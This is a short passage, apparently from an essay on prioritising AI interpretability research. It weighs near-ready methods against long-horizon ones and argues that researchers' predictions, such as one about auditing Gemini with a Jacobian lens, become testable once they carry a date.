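The chance is 65 per cent over ten years but only 27 per cent over three. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within three years should therefore put more money into methods that are nearly ready, unless a finding is valuable enough to make up for the lower odds. Faster research could change this calculation, since AI agents can now run many interpretability experiments that people used to do by hand.

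It is easier to judge whether a finding is worth waiting on when researchers say what use they expect from it and by when. Nanda, for instance, predicts that the Jacobian lens will be moderately useful for auditing Gemini, mostly by suggesting hypotheses that auditors hadn't considered. Adding a date would make that prediction testable.
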